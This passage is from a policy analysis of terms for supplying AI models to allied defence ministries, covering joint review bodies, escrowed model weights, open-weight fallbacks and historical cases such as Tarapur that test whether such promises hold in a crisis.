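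The value of a joint review body depends on what happens when its members disagree. If service continues until they agree, Washington has given up its power to cut off an ally quickly, but if service stops, the ally has gained only the right to complain. As a compromise, the supplier's government could suspend a use for, say, ten days, after which service would resume unless the body confirmed the suspension. A neutral chair with access to both countries' secrets would have to cast the deciding vote. South Korea's commission with the United States shows that allies can create standing bodies for sensitive technology, but it discusses policy and does not rule on alleged breaches.

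The ally's own inspectors are the best safeguard against secret misuse, if the supplier can trust them. The agreement could require them to tell both governments if they find the model in an unapproved system. It could also give the supplier a say in appointing them or a right to ask for a second opinion.

Escrow means leaving something with a third party who hands it over if certain events occur. Software companies sometimes deposit their source code this way, so that customers can maintain a product if its maker goes bankrupt. Here the company would deposit an encrypted copy of the model's weights, perhaps in a vault in the ministry's country. The ministry could use it only if the company or its government withdrew the service without the agreed notice.

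Companies would be reluctant to put a copy of a model's weights in escrow for an allied defence ministry, because the weights are among their most valuable assets and foreign spies would want them. The two sides could split the decryption key between, for example, the escrow agent and a judge, so that neither could open the copy alone. Washington would also have to license the release beforehand, because handing over the weights without a licence could be an illegal export. The ministry would need processors to run the model and staff who had practised using them.

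An open-weight model from Mistral would give the ministry much of the same protection without negotiation. But the escrowed copy would be the one its analysts had already tested and learned to use, which matters when there is no time to evaluate a replacement. Once the ministry had that copy, neither the company nor Washington could switch it off if the ministry used it to choose targets. The agreement could reduce this risk by keeping the ally's inspectors in charge of the machines that run it.

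The terms work better together. Notice backed by an escrowed copy or an open-weight fallback would protect the ministry reasonably well, while a list of approved systems and independent inspectors would give the supplier fair assurance about how its products are used. If the ally wanted only the protection, it would be asking for something close to AI that no foreigner can switch off. A supplier that offered only the list and inspectors would be asking for weapons-style control without offering a reliable service.

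### Whether promises survive a crisis

The strongest reason to doubt that terms agreed in advance will hold is that governments break agreements when they feel threatened. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear power station for 30 years. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress overrode the agreement by barring nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India had kept Tarapur itself under inspection, as it had promised, but Washington stopped supplying the plant and France took over in the early 1980s.

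Foreign governments that buy American arms accept a similar risk. Under the Arms Export Control Act, every government-to-government sales contract must let the United States cancel or suspend it in "unusual and compelling circumstances" if the national interest requires. The Act also provides for refunds. Washington is unlikely to give an ally firmer rights to an AI model than to a fighter aircraft.

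The validated end-user scheme showed how quickly permission can end. In October 2023 the United States gave the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix open-ended permission to bring American equipment into their chip factories in China. In August 2025 a different administration announced that it would withdraw the permission after 120 days, though there was no suggestion that the companies had broken the terms. It then granted one-year licences instead, so the companies kept working but had to apply every year. The AI Diffusion Rule, with its list of favoured allies, had lasted only four months.

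Other promises have lasted. Japan's advance consent has continued from Ronald Reagan's presidency to Donald Trump's. The Biden administration introduced the AUKUS exemption, and the Trump administration made it final in December 2025 and widened it slightly. Congress had reviewed the Japanese agreement and ordered the AUKUS exemption, so a new president could not end either as easily as BIS withdrew the Korean companies' status. Industries on each side also wanted both arrangements to continue. AI guarantees in a letter from the Commerce Secretary would have neither advantage. A government-to-government agreement approved by Congress would be safer, although Congress can also change its mind, as it did over Tarapur.

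Allies can break their promises as well, as Israel reportedly did with American cluster munitions. A ministry under attack might ignore the list of approved systems, especially if a model could find missile launchers faster than its officers could. A supplier that expected this might hesitate to promise six months' notice or to store a copy of the weights in the ally's capital.

Advance terms can still make a broken promise less damaging. If Washington had to refund the ministry and pay for its move to another system, officials would at least have to consider that cost before sending the order. A published procedure would also let other customers see a breach and start looking for suppliers elsewhere. The ministry's best protection would be the preparations it made in peacetime, such as storing a spare model and rehearsing the switch, because those would work even if Washington broke the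 agreement.
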